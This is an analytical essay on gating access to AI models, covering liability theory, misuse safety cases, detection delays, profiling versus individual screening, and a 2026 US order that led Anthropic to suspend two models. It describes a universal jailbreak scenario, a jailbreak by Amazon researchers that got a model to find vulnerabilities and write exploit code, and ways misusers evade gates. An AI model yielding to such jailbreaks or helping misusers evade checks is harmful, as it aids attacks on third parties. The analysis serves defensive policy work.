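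*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives a numerical example in which an accident would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on who causes it. The regulator doesn't know which parties are the most dangerous, so it has to set the same standard for all of them. The best such standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on precautions. Liability does better than this standard if every party has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, but worse if every party has $60,000 and a 50% chance.

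Using both a regulatory standard and liability is often best. In the case with $80,000 and a 90% chance, the regulator can lower the standard to $70, because fear of being sued leads the more dangerous parties to spend more than that anyway. In the case with $60,000 and a 50% chance, liability is too weak to add anything, and the standard has to stay at $86.12.

People also need more wealth to be deterred by liability for harm than by a penalty for the act itself. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) considers an act that brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only after harm deters this person only if they have at least 500 to lose, while a penalty for every such act deters them if they have 50. When neither penalty would work, as with polluters who are hard to catch, it may be best to prevent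 the act, for example by fencing off the reservoir they would pollute.

An access gate, like the fence, is meant to prevent the act, while removing a user punishes the act and a lawsuit follows the harm. The argument for the fence applies well to serious misuse, because a person who could do $10 million of damage can rarely pay for it, and may be anonymous or in a country where no victim can sue. Removal is also a weak penalty, because losing access matters little to someone who has finished or can go elsewhere.

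The argument about knowledge weighs against a strict gate. Applicants know what they intend and the operator doesn't, so a check before access is less precise than monitoring what people do. Shavell's model also concerns people who may be careless, and a standard of care makes them safer, but someone who intends harm can meet an entry requirement and remain just as dangerous.

The model fits approved organisations better, since their main failing is likely to be carelessness, such as leaving an API key where a thief can find it. A large company that would have to pay for the consequences has a reason to protect its keys better than the operator requires. The operator can therefore use a somewhat lighter entrance check for such companies, provided they have assets at stake and investigators could trace misuse to their accounts.

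A small firm may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too little to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on frontier AI, explains how compulsory insurance can help by making the firm pay for its risk in advance through premiums. The insurance has to be compulsory because the firm gains little by insuring against damages it could never pay. An operator could require insurance for its most permissive tier, which would give insurers a reason to examine how the firm protects its keys. But the premiums would keep out some honest small firms.

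Shavell's regulator tries to minimise society's total losses, but a private operator may have other priorities. It pays for the checks, while excluded users bear most of the harm from wrongful exclusion and victims bear most of the harm from misuse. If it considers only its own losses, it may make the gate too lenient or too strict, depending on whether it worries more about losing sales or about a scandal.

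### A safety case that counts time

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches one for a hypothetical AI assistant. It concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need at least two weeks to attempt some large-scale harm.

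The paper measures safeguards by how much time they cost such a person. Its estimate of risk is

yearly harm = number of attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

The average depends on how long novices are willing to persist and how much they can achieve in that time. The developer estimates the yearly harm with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

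This calculation counts a ban as lost time. In the main test, hired attackers try to get harmful answers. They aren't actually banned, but they learn when they would have been, and the developer adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team estimates how long it takes to get past the know-your-customer check and open a new account, and experts adjust the estimate for methods the testers can't legally try.

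Suppose a novice needs 40 days to finish a harmful project and would be banned four times in that period. If each new identity takes five days to obtain, the project takes 60 days, and novices who would give up between day 40 and day 60 now fail. A check can therefore prevent harm even when every misuser eventually gets past it.

The break-even calculation assumes that removed misusers stay out, but they may return. With a mean detection delay of 2 days, someone who needs 10 days of access and returns after each ban would be removed five times on average before finishing. If they can open a new account within minutes and continue where they left off, they will almost certainly finish, so q is close to 100% instead of 0.7%. Fast detection can therefore replace a strict gate only if bans last. An operator with fast detection might drop the purpose check but keep identity proofing to keep banned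 users from returning.

Clymer and colleagues also consider how quickly a developer must respond when its safeguards fail for everyone. They assume a response time of one month, which they call arbitrary. In their simulation, someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes the assistant answer any question. Novices still need time to complete their projects, so the risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable level, and a one-month response is fast enough.

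That conclusion assumes that harmful projects take a long time. The paper says a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and it leaves such fast harms as an open problem. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts at misuse, though publicity could well do so. The paper's estimate doesn't count the burden on legitimate users who are refused, so a developer could meet the target by excluding nearly everyone. An operator can use a safety case to set the minimum level of protection, but needs something like the break-even calculation to judge whether to go further.

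Later models estimate some of the inputs in more detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the effect of AI into factors, including the volume, targets and effectiveness of attacks, and examines how much each contributes to the uncertainty. The 2025 safety case instead fixes the number of attempts, and AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.

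*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also argues for setting misuse thresholds by expected harm, taking into account how a developer releases the model. Its cyber model could be calibrated with public incident data, but the paper found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical threshold. Harm is therefore hardest to estimate in biology, where fast detection may also help least.

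### Ways of buying time for detection

Besides granting full access or refusing it, an operator can slow misusers down so that monitoring has more time to catch them, or limit what they can do before they are caught.

**Probation** gives newly admitted users only limited capabilities for a set period. If a misuser starts work immediately and the mean delay is 20 days, monitoring has a 78% chance of catching them during a 30-day probation. But a patient misuser can behave well for 30 days, and a thief can steal an account that has already completed probation. Legitimate users also have to wait. If waiting costs each of them a hypothetical $50, the total for the 980,000 whom the gate admits is $49 million, about as much as the harm the gate prevents. Probation therefore makes more sense for a small, dangerous tier than for a large one.

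**Rate limits** cap how much a user can do in a day. If a limit doubles the length of a 10-day intrusion, the chance of finishing before removal seems to fall from 61% to 37%. But a slower misuser also produces less evidence each day, and if that doubles the whole delay before removal, the chance stays at 61%. The limit still helps when part of the delay, such as the wait for human review, doesn't depend on the misuser's pace. If the 20-day delay consists of 12 days until the alarm and 8 days of review, halving the pace raises the delay to 32 days instead of 40, and the chance of finishing falls to about 54%. Rate limits work better against distillation than against someone who needs only one answer.

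**A lower tier of access during review**, as in Anthropic's programme, makes waiting less costly for legitimate users. If it reduces the example's average cost of wrongful exclusion from $500 to $200, the break-even base rate with a 20-day delay falls from about 1 in 323,000 to about 1 in 539,000. The user's work in the lower tier also gives reviewers evidence that wasn't in the application. The tier must exclude answers that would do immediate harm, because the review would finish too late to prevent it.

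**Temporary suspension** does something similar after a user has been admitted. Clymer and colleagues describe safeguards that begin with a temporary suspension for repeated suspicious requests, followed by a warning and then a ban, with human review and a report to the authorities in serious cases. A short suspension stops a misuser while someone investigates, and harms a legitimate user less than a mistaken ban would.

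**Staged release** opens a capability to a small group and then to larger ones. It gives the provider time to find weaknesses in its safeguards while few people could exploit them, and gives defenders in the group a head start. But a first stage without misuse is almost no evidence that misuse will remain rare. If 1 in 100,000 users is a misuser, there is about a 90% chance that a first group of 10,000 contains none. The provider should use this stage to test its alarms, and expand only as fast as it could restrict access again. It can't restrict access again after publishing a model's weights.

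### Where the calculation can mislead

The harm from one misuser, H, is the hardest input to estimate, but the operator only needs to know whether it is above a threshold. In the example, the gate is worthwhile if H is more than about $3.1 million with a 20-day delay, or about $278 million with a 2-day delay. Experts who can't agree on a figure for H may still agree on whether it is above the threshold. However, the threshold depends on the base rate of misusers. If that rate could be ten times higher or lower than assumed, the 20-day threshold could be anywhere from $310,000 to $31 million.

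Very rare catastrophes can dominate the average harm per misuser even if none has ever been recorded. Suppose that one misuser in 10,000 would cause $100 billion of damage and the others $10 million each. The average is then about $20 million, but past cases would almost always suggest $10 million. If 10 of every million applicants are misusers, only about one in a thousand groups of a million applicants would include a catastrophic one. An operator that relies on past incidents will therefore underestimate H.

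It is easy to justify any gate by imagining a large enough disaster. One safeguard is to ask whether the check would stop the person who could cause it. That person is probably better prepared than most, so the check's sensitivity to them may be 10% instead of 80%. Adding the possible catastrophe would then raise the average harm the check stops from $8 million per misuser to about $9 million, rather than the $16 million implied by 80% sensitivity. The operator should estimate sensitivity and harm separately for each type of misuser, since a single average can hide that the gate works worst against the most dangerous ones.

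Once misusers know the gate's requirements, they can adapt by registering a company early, buying a verified account, or splitting the work so that less of it needs the gated capability. With a 20-day delay, the example's gate is worthwhile only if s × (1 − D) is above about 25%. A sensitivity of 80% leaves a wide margin. But if misusers learn to pass the check half the time, and half of those it stops find an equivalent elsewhere, the product falls to 25% and the gate only about breaks even.

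Attackers may also work faster. If they know that monitoring takes about two days to catch them, they have a reason to automate the 10-day task and finish it in one day. The chance that they finish before removal then rises from 0.7% to about 61%, even if monitoring doesn't change. A gate that wasn't worthwhile at first can therefore become worthwhile later, so the operator should repeat the calculation when attackers get faster, as well as when open-weight models catch up.

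## Excluding whole groups or screening individuals

An operator can refuse everyone in a class, such as the citizens of one country or companies of one type, instead of examining each applicant. This takes little effort, but it usually turns away far more legitimate users per misuser than individual checks do, because nearly everyone in even a risky class is legitimate. If misuse is more common in a class than elsewhere, membership is more useful as a reason to check an applicant more closely than as a reason to refuse them.

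### The error rates of a group rule

Suppose 100,000 of the 1,000,000 applicants in the invented example belong to one group, and misuse is five times as common among them as among everyone else. On average, the group contains about 3.6 of the 10 misusers. That is 1 in 28,000 of its members, compared with 1 in 140,000 of the other applicants.

Excluding the group works like a check with a sensitivity of 36% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It turns away about 28,000 legitimate users for each misuser it stops, while the individual check turns away 2,500. At the earlier hypothetical cost of $500 per wrongful exclusion, excluding the group costs about $14 million per misuser stopped, which is more than the $10 million of harm a misuser does in the example, even if all the harm happens immediately.

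The operator could also exclude the group and check everyone else individually. This would stop 8.7 misusers instead of the 8 stopped by the individual check alone, but it would turn away 118,000 legitimate users instead of 20,000. The gain is small because the individual check would have caught most of the group's misusers anyway. About 137,000 more legitimate users would be turned away for each additional misuser stopped.

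An operator may still prefer to exclude the whole group because the excluded users bear most of the cost of wrongful exclusions. Excluding the group saves the operator $500,000 on checks at $5 each, while the extra wrongful exclusions cost $49 million. Banks have a similar incentive to drop a whole class of customers instead of assessing each one.

### Why a large group makes a poor check

The ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate (s/f) is 40 for the individual check but only 3.6 for the group rule.

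The size of the group limits this ratio. If the group makes up a share w of all applicants, it also makes up almost exactly w of *legitimate* applicants, because misusers are so rare. This share is the rule's false-positive rate. The rule's sensitivity is the group's share of misusers, which can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't be much above 1/w. For a group with 10% of applicants, the ratio can't exceed about 10, even if the group contains every misuser.

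If misuse is r times as common in the group as elsewhere, the ratio is approximately

s/f ≈ r / (1 + w(r − 1))

The ratio can't exceed r either, so making the group smaller helps only if misuse is also heavily concentrated in it.

| Group's share of applicants | Ratio if misuse is 5 times as common | 20 times | 100 times | Limit (1/w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| **1%** | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50 | 100 |
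| **0.1%** | 5.0 | 19.6 | 91 | 1,000 |

Excluding a group that makes up 1% of applicants would match the individual check only if the group were about 66 times as risky as everyone else, and excluding a group that makes up more than 2.5% could never match it. A short list of named organisations with a record of misuse might be that risky, but a country that supplies a tenth of the applicants is too large for its exclusion to match the check.

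The operator will also struggle to find out how risky a group is. Suppose it somehow identified all 10 misusers and found that 3 belonged to the group. There would be a 7% chance of finding at least that many even if the group were no riskier than average.

The count also depends on where the operator looks. If the operator catches 80% of misuse in a group it watches closely and 40% elsewhere, the group's risk relative to other users will look twice as high as it is. If the operator responds by watching the group even more closely, the apparent difference will grow.

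### Choosing whom to examine

A provider can also use groups to decide which admitted accounts a reviewer should examine. Press (2009) showed in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* that, under certain conditions, choosing people at random works at least as well as examining them in proportion to how suspicious they are, where someone nine times as suspicious as another person gets nine times as many checks.

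Press imagined one culprit in a large population and an examiner who knows each person's probability of being the culprit. The examiner sets each person's chance of being picked, then picks at random and may pick the same person repeatedly. Airport checks work roughly like this if screeners don't remember whom they have already searched.

Take 100 people, 10 of whom carry half the suspicion. Each of these 10 has a 5% chance of being the culprit, and each of the other 90 has a chance of about 0.56%, or one-ninth as much. The examiner could pick people in three ways:

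- **At random.** Each check has a 1% chance of finding the culprit, so the search takes 100 checks on average.
- **In proportion to suspicion.** If the culprit is one of the 10 suspects, the search takes 20 checks on average. If the culprit is one of the other 90, it takes 180. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is again 100.
- **In proportion to the square root of suspicion.** The examiner picks each suspect three times as often as each other person, instead of nine times. The two averages are then 40 and 120, so the overall average is 80.

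Checking people in proportion to suspicion wastes effort by examining the same innocent suspects repeatedly. Checking in proportion to the square root of suspicion is the best compromise between looking where the culprit probably is and looking everywhere else. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i is the culprit and qᵢ the chance that a given check picks that person. If person i is the culprit, the search takes 1/qᵢ checks on average, so the overall average is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ. Given that the qᵢ must add up to 1, this sum is smallest when each qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ.

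In the invented example, where misuse is five times as common in the group, a reviewer following this rule would examine its members about 2.2 times as often as other people. Finding a given misuser would then take only about 10% fewer checks than with random selection, even if the operator knows the group's risk exactly and uses it in the best way.

The result depends heavily on the examiner not remembering who has already been checked. An examiner who keeps records could check each of the 100 people once, starting with the suspects, and would find the culprit after about 30 checks on average. An AI provider that links accounts and logs its reviews can do this, so it shouldn't apply the square-root rule to a one-off review of every account.

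Press also considers checks that recognise the culprit only some of the time. Records then help less, because even a perfectly organised examiner must recheck people, which narrows the advantage over the square-root rule. The examiner should also check people more often if their guilt is harder to recognise. For a provider, these people could include security testers whose honest work looks like an attack.

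The other assumptions are that the probabilities are accurate, that the culprit doesn't react to the checks, and that the only aim is to find the culprit quickly. Scientific American's *Face Value* calls accurate probabilities "a tall order". UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010) reports that Press said racial profiling did no better than uniform random sampling. That matches the calculation for checks in proportion to suspicion, but the square-root rule would do somewhat better if the probabilities were accurate.

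### How misusers get round a group rule

Misusers are likely to react. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, studied a US system that used a computer profile to select airline passengers for extra searches. They used statistics and simulation to argue that a terrorist cell could defeat it by learning which members the system selected and using the others for an attack. Random searches don't have this weakness, because a passenger who isn't searched today may still be searched tomorrow.

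Misusers can work out a secret profile, but a published rule excluding a group from an AI model is even easier to learn. Misusers in the group know in advance that their applications will fail, and can recruit someone outside it to apply instead. If half of them did this successfully, excluding the group would turn away about 56,000 legitimate users for each misuser stopped. If 72% did, the rule would stop only 1 of the 10 misusers, no better than refusing a tenth of all applicants at random.

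A recruited outsider may demand money, report the plan or fail an identity check, so the rule could still stop opportunists. But it gives the least protection against organised groups, which have more people to choose from.

*Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, by Persico and Todd, extends an economic model of police searches to drivers who can change some of their characteristics to avoid attention. An operator choosing a group rule should similarly ask how easily members could formally leave the group. For example, a company can move its registration to another country more easily than its engineers can change nationality.

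### How groups respond to being checked

Checks can also change how many people attempt misuse. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 2001) models this effect in police searches of cars for drugs. In the model, police try to find as many drug carriers as possible for their effort, and drivers consider the chance of a search before deciding whether to carry drugs.

Suppose a driver carrying drugs gains u if the police don't search the car and loses j if they do. Carrying drugs is worthwhile only if the police search less than a fraction u/(u + j) of similar cars. If a driver gains 1 unit or loses 9, that threshold is 10%. For a group whose members gain 2 units and lose the same 9, it is about 18%.

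Police who find more drugs in one group will search it more often, which deters some of its members from carrying drugs. If searches take the same effort in both groups, this continues until a search is equally likely to find drugs in either. Unprejudiced police may therefore search one group more often, but the share of their searches that find drugs (the hit rate) should be the same in both. A lower hit rate in one group suggests that the police are willing to search its members on weaker grounds.

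Knowles and colleagues applied this test to about 1,600 searches on a Maryland motorway between 1995 and 1999. About 63% of the drivers searched were Black, although Black drivers made up 18% of motorists on that road in an earlier study. In a later version of the paper, Knowles and colleagues report that police found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers they searched, 32% of the white drivers and 11% of the Hispanic drivers. By this test, the figures are consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers but suggest prejudice against Hispanic drivers, although the sample included only 97 Hispanic drivers.

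Antonovics and Knight (2005), in *A New Look at Racial Profiling*, show that the test can fail under other reasonable assumptions about how police and drivers behave. *Racial Profiling Without Efficiency Gains*, by Feigenberg and Miller (2020), addresses another problem, which is that average hit rates don't measure the effect of one more or one fewer search. Two groups may both have a hit rate of 30%, but the least suspicious driver searched may have a 25% chance of carrying drugs in one group and a 5% chance in the other. Police could then find more drugs with the same number of searches by moving some from the second group to the first.

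An operator that compares its bans by group could make the same mistake. Even if reviews lead to bans equally often in two groups, the operator may still be reviewing the wrong number of accounts in one or both. It should look at the weakest cases it chose to review in each group.

Law professor Bernard Harcourt objects that groups may respond to checks to different degrees. In *Against Prediction* (2007), he argues that profiling can increase total crime if the profiled group is less responsive than everyone else. Police who search that group more have less time for other people, who then commit more crimes because they are less likely to be caught. This increase can exceed any drop in crime among the profiled group. Shalizi, in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, calls the underlying model basic but compelling, while Moskos, in a review, finds the argument more intriguing as theory than as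 practice.

In the invented example, moving a few reviews to the risky group would raise total misuse only if everyone else responded more than five times as strongly as the risky group to a change in review rate. Suppose the operator reviews accounts in both groups at the same rate, then moves enough reviews to raise the risky group's rate by 9% and lower everyone else's by 1%. If misuse in each group changed by the same percentage as its review rate, but in the opposite direction, the risky group would have 0.32 fewer misusers and the others 0.06 more.

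Such a gap is possible but would need evidence. Highly determined misusers in any group may hardly be deterred, in which case catching them matters more than deterrence. Harcourt's warning applies most clearly to an operator that excludes one group and then relaxes its checks on everyone else, because most misusers in the example are outside the excluded group.

### Trusted-traveller schemes

Airports have also tried the reverse of profiling. Trusted-traveller schemes, such as PreCheck, run by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), give lighter screening to people who volunteer for a background check, so that security staff can spend more time on everyone else. This resembles a trusted-access programme because people earn better treatment by providing evidence about themselves.

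An attacker with no criminal record might pass the background check. ASIS's *Is It Really Possible to Trust Travelers?* (2011) describes fear of such an attacker as the main reason the TSA had been slow to set up a trusted traveler scheme. *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, a RAND working paper by Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011), models what would happen if attackers tried to join.

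In the main example, ordinary screening catches 80 of 100 attackers, so 20 get through. The background check rejects 70% of attackers who apply for trusted status and 20% of other applicants. Rejected attackers go through the ordinary line, which now has more resources for each passenger. The table shows how many attackers get through when the authorities reduce screening for trusted travellers by the best possible amount, up to 75%.

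| Share of the public applying | No attackers apply | 25% of attackers apply | All attackers apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 18.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| **25%** | 14.8 | 18.5 | 20.0 |
| **50%** | 8.9 | 13.3 | 19.6 |

The scheme can improve security even when some attackers join, if enough honest travellers join too. If few honest travellers join, the savings are too small to make up for the attackers in the lighter line. A better background check also helps. When half the public and all the attackers apply, a check that rejects 90% of attackers and 10% of others reduces the number of attackers who get through from 19.6 to 13.3.

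These are best-case results, because Jackson and colleagues assumed that the authorities know how much to relax screening. In practice, the authorities would have to guess how many attackers had applied, and in some cases relaxing screening too far would let more attackers through than having no scheme. The researchers also had to assume the detection rates, since the real ones weren't public.

The benefits disappear if the authorities don't use the savings to screen other passengers. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) also stresses this condition. An AI provider can do something similar by quickly approving applicants with strong evidence and giving its reviewers more time for doubtful ones. If the provider only reduces the reviewers' workload, the service becomes more convenient but no safer.

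The comparison fails in one important respect, because the RAND model assumes that an attacker in the trusted line can do no more damage than one in the ordinary line. A trusted-access programme gives its members a more dangerous capability, so a misuser who gets in may do much more harm than one who doesn't. The provider can't assume that better checks on other users will offset that extra harm.

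Jackson and colleagues also consider trusted travellers who become dangerous later, or whom terrorists trick or coerce into carrying a weapon. They keep at least a quarter of ordinary screening for everyone to guard against coercion. To catch members who become dangerous after joining, they suggest repeating the background check once or twice a year at unpredictable times, though this might double or triple the cost per member. The same risks apply to verified users of an AI model.

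There is much less evidence from schemes in operation. AviationPros' *TSA, Analysts Question Security Value of Registered Traveler Program* reports that members of Registered Traveler, a private scheme that preceded PreCheck, went through the same screening as everyone else because the TSA rejected the industry's claims about its security value. Skift (2016) reports a study that credited PreCheck with economic and security benefits and much shorter waits at a handful of airports. Waiting times are easy to measure, but attacks are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that screening had improved.

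### When a group rule does better

Excluding a whole group can work better than checking individuals if the check reveals almost nothing. In the example, with a false-positive rate of 2%, the check remains better than excluding the group until its sensitivity falls from 80% to about 7%. Sensitivity could fall that low against an adversary such as a state-backed team with genuine passports and real jobs. In that case, the operator should compare the two methods by how well they stop such teams.

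Immediate harm also strengthens the case for excluding a group, but isn't enough on its own. If the operator already checks everyone individually, excluding the group as well is worthwhile only if each misuser would do more than about $68 million of harm. A capability that might cause a catastrophe could meet this threshold, as long as the excluded misusers couldn't obtain it elsewhere.

Group membership must also be easy to verify and hard to change. A passport is reasonably good evidence of nationality, but people can disguise their location, and owners can conceal their ownership through a chain of companies. If tracing ownership takes as much work as an individual review, the group rule loses its main practical advantage. The rule also becomes ineffective if most of the misusers it targets can find someone outside the group to apply for them.

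The best reason for a group rule, such as restricting access to AI models by nationality or ownership, may be that a state can coerce the group's members. An individual check can miss this risk because the applicants themselves intend nothing wrong. The state's legal power over them is evidence of risk, and it applies to everyone in the group.

The rule should then depend on who the state actually has power over. Someone who emigrated with their family 20 years ago may be beyond the government's power, while a foreign company with a factory in the country may not be. Excluding all citizens would block the emigrant but admit the company. The operator could instead ask where an organisation's staff, assets and controlling owners are.

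Even when all these conditions hold, they justify denying the group only the capability that creates the danger. For example, a state's ability to seize a tool for attacking power grids does not justify denying its citizens help with fixing ordinary software flaws.

### Closer checks instead of exclusion

An operator that believes a group is riskier can require stronger evidence from its members without excluding them. For example, it could apply the earlier strict setting, which stops 90% of misusers and 5% of legitimate users, only to that group and keep the original check for everyone else.

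| Policy | Misusers stopped | Legitimate users turned away | Additional legitimate users turned away per additional misuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original check for everyone** | 8.0 | 20,000 | — |
| **Strict check for the group, original for others** | 8.4 | 23,000 | 8,400 |
| **Strict check for everyone** | 9.0 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| **Exclude the group, original check for others** | 8.7 | 118,000 | 137,000 |

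The last column compares each policy with the original check. With a 20-day detection delay, stopping one more misuser prevents about $6 million of harm. Turning away 8,400 legitimate users costs about $4.2 million, so stricter checks on the group are worthwhile, although stricter checks on everyone aren't. Excluding the group would turn the original check's net benefit of $33.5 million into a loss of about $11 million.

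Closer checks are still worthwhile only if the group is riskier, and in this example misuse has to be about three times as common there as elsewhere. An operator that knows of only a few cases can't tell whether misuse is three times as common, five times as common or equally common, so it should have some other reason to expect a difference, such as a law that lets a government commandeer a company's accounts.

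The check must also use evidence that separates misusers from honest members of the group. If a government can coerce a company, another copy of the director's passport won't help the provider judge that risk. The provider would learn more by asking who can give the staff orders, where the staff store their access keys, and whether the company would have to tell the provider about a government demand.

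Research on police searches also supports using more detailed evidence. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* discusses officers who frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. It argues that frisking only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon would find almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks, especially of minorities. Weapons are much more common than serious misuse of AI, though, so the police had far more cases from which to estimate individual risk.

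### The moral dispute

Even an accurate group rule may wrong the people it excludes. Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), defends decisions based on statistically sound generalisations. A minimum driving age, for example, keeps some careful young drivers off the road, but few people consider it an insult. Assessing individual evidence also relies on generalisations. A reviewer trusts a professional certificate because most people who hold one are competent, without knowing whether this applicant is.

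Since any workable rule generalises, Schauer's argument shifts the debate to which generalisations an operator should use. Accuracy alone doesn't make a generalisation acceptable, and Schauer accepts that using race or ethnicity can do enough social damage to outweigh its value as evidence.

Many people feel that an excluded applicant has a right to be treated as an individual. Philosophers disagree about what that requires. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that it means taking account of all the relevant information one can reasonably obtain, and that this is compatible with using statistics. Benjamin Eidelson connects it to autonomy. In his view, a decision-maker should give reasonable weight to how people have used their freedom to shape their own lives, and shouldn't treat their future choices as settled by their group membership.

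Both views make it hard to justify excluding a researcher whose published work and references the operator could easily examine. Lippert-Rasmussen would object that the operator ignored useful information, and Eidelson would object that it disregarded the researcher's own choices. Closer checks fit both views better because the applicant's own record can still change the outcome. The disagreement matters more in practice when that evidence is hard to obtain, or when the danger comes from a state that can coerce the researcher regardless of their choices.

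*Risk assessment tools in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry* argues that it is too restrictive to demand that such tools use only individual information, such as a person's declared plans, and points out that an interviewer who gathers this information may have demographic biases. According to the paper, many critics object only to certain groupings, such as those that people didn't choose or that have suffered historical oppression. On that view, refusing firms without an accreditation is easier to defend than refusing people by nationality, which most acquire at birth. The difference is smaller if only some nationalities can obtain the accreditation.

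Group rules also burden the same people every time. Suppose an honest security researcher applies to five providers whose individual checks each have a 2% false-positive rate. If the errors are independent, the researcher has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal, but almost no chance of being refused by all five. If all five providers exclude the researcher's group, all five will refuse the researcher. Two systems with the same total number of wrongful exclusions can therefore have very different effects on people's careers.

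Press's example has the same problem. When the examiner picks people in proportion to suspicion, he checks each innocent suspect about five times before finding the culprit, compared with about twice under the square-root rule and once under random selection. Picking in proportion to suspicion takes as many checks in total as random selection, but concentrates them on a tenth of the population.

Being singled out can hurt even if the check is short. *The Context-Variable Self and Autonomy*, based on interviews with airline passengers, uses the term "threat misrecognition" for the experience of travellers who saw themselves as part of a safe "common us" but were treated as dangerous by security staff. The $500 cost of a wrongful exclusion in the example covers lost work at most, so the calculation probably understates the harm to people who are repeatedly treated this way.

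Knowles and colleagues define an outcome as fair when people who differ only in race face the same chance of a search. By this standard, a system can be unfair without any prejudice, because the police use race to find more drugs. They mention that paying the more heavily searched group could restore fairness if money can compensate for the searches. An AI provider that checks one group more closely could similarly pay for the extra documents and move the group's members to the front of the review queue. It can't offer a faster review to applicants it excludes, because it doesn't review them.

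## What happened when access was restricted by nationality, ownership or organisation

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned the models off for everyone. Governments and developers have found it easier to restrict access by ownership or organisation, but no one has published a measurement of how much misuse any of these restrictions prevented.

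### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Formally, Lutnick required a licence for any such access. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*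 (2026) reports that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening. Willison (2026), a software developer whose script queried Fable 5 about once a minute, logged the cut-off at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic said the shutdown was complete because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because an address shows at most where a user is, and the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

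Even a passport might not have shown whether a user counted as a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that US export rules don't count lawful residents as foreign persons. A check that looked only at passports would wrongly stop a French engineer who is a lawful resident, so the provider would also need evidence of residence status.

Many requests also reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that an order like this can extend to internal tools and automated agents if foreign employees use them, even indirectly. The provider may see only the customer's API key, so it would have to rely on each customer to know its employees' nationalities and which employee caused each request.

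With more than one evening, Anthropic could have checked many of its users. But it described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and checking even 100 million of them would cost $200 million at Wybitul's upper limit of $2 per user.

A rule that excludes a group saves the operator no work unless the operator already knows who belongs to the group. To exclude only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of every user, including Americans. Without those checks, it could be sure of complying only by cutting off everyone, which amounts to a false-positive rate of 100%. The government could have reduced the damage by setting a deadline several weeks away or by exempting organisations that had already verified their staff.

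### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details, and that the company understood the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The two explanations are compatible, since a jailbreak would matter more if a foreign intelligence service could use it.

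The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

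Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But two others who knew of Amazon's findings, both of whom opposed the order, gave similar accounts. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen a copy of the findings. She said the issue involved prompts designed for defensive work, not mass exploitation. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, had spoken to technical staff involved and said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models.

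The government hasn't published a comparable technical case. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government may have been worried about how damaging a failure would be rather than how likely it was.

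Restricting access by nationality is also a poor defence against jailbreaks. A prompt that gets past the safeguards works for an American criminal as well as for a foreign spy, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit an American to type it. Stopping the jailbreak requires changing the safeguards, which protects against both domestic and foreign misuse.

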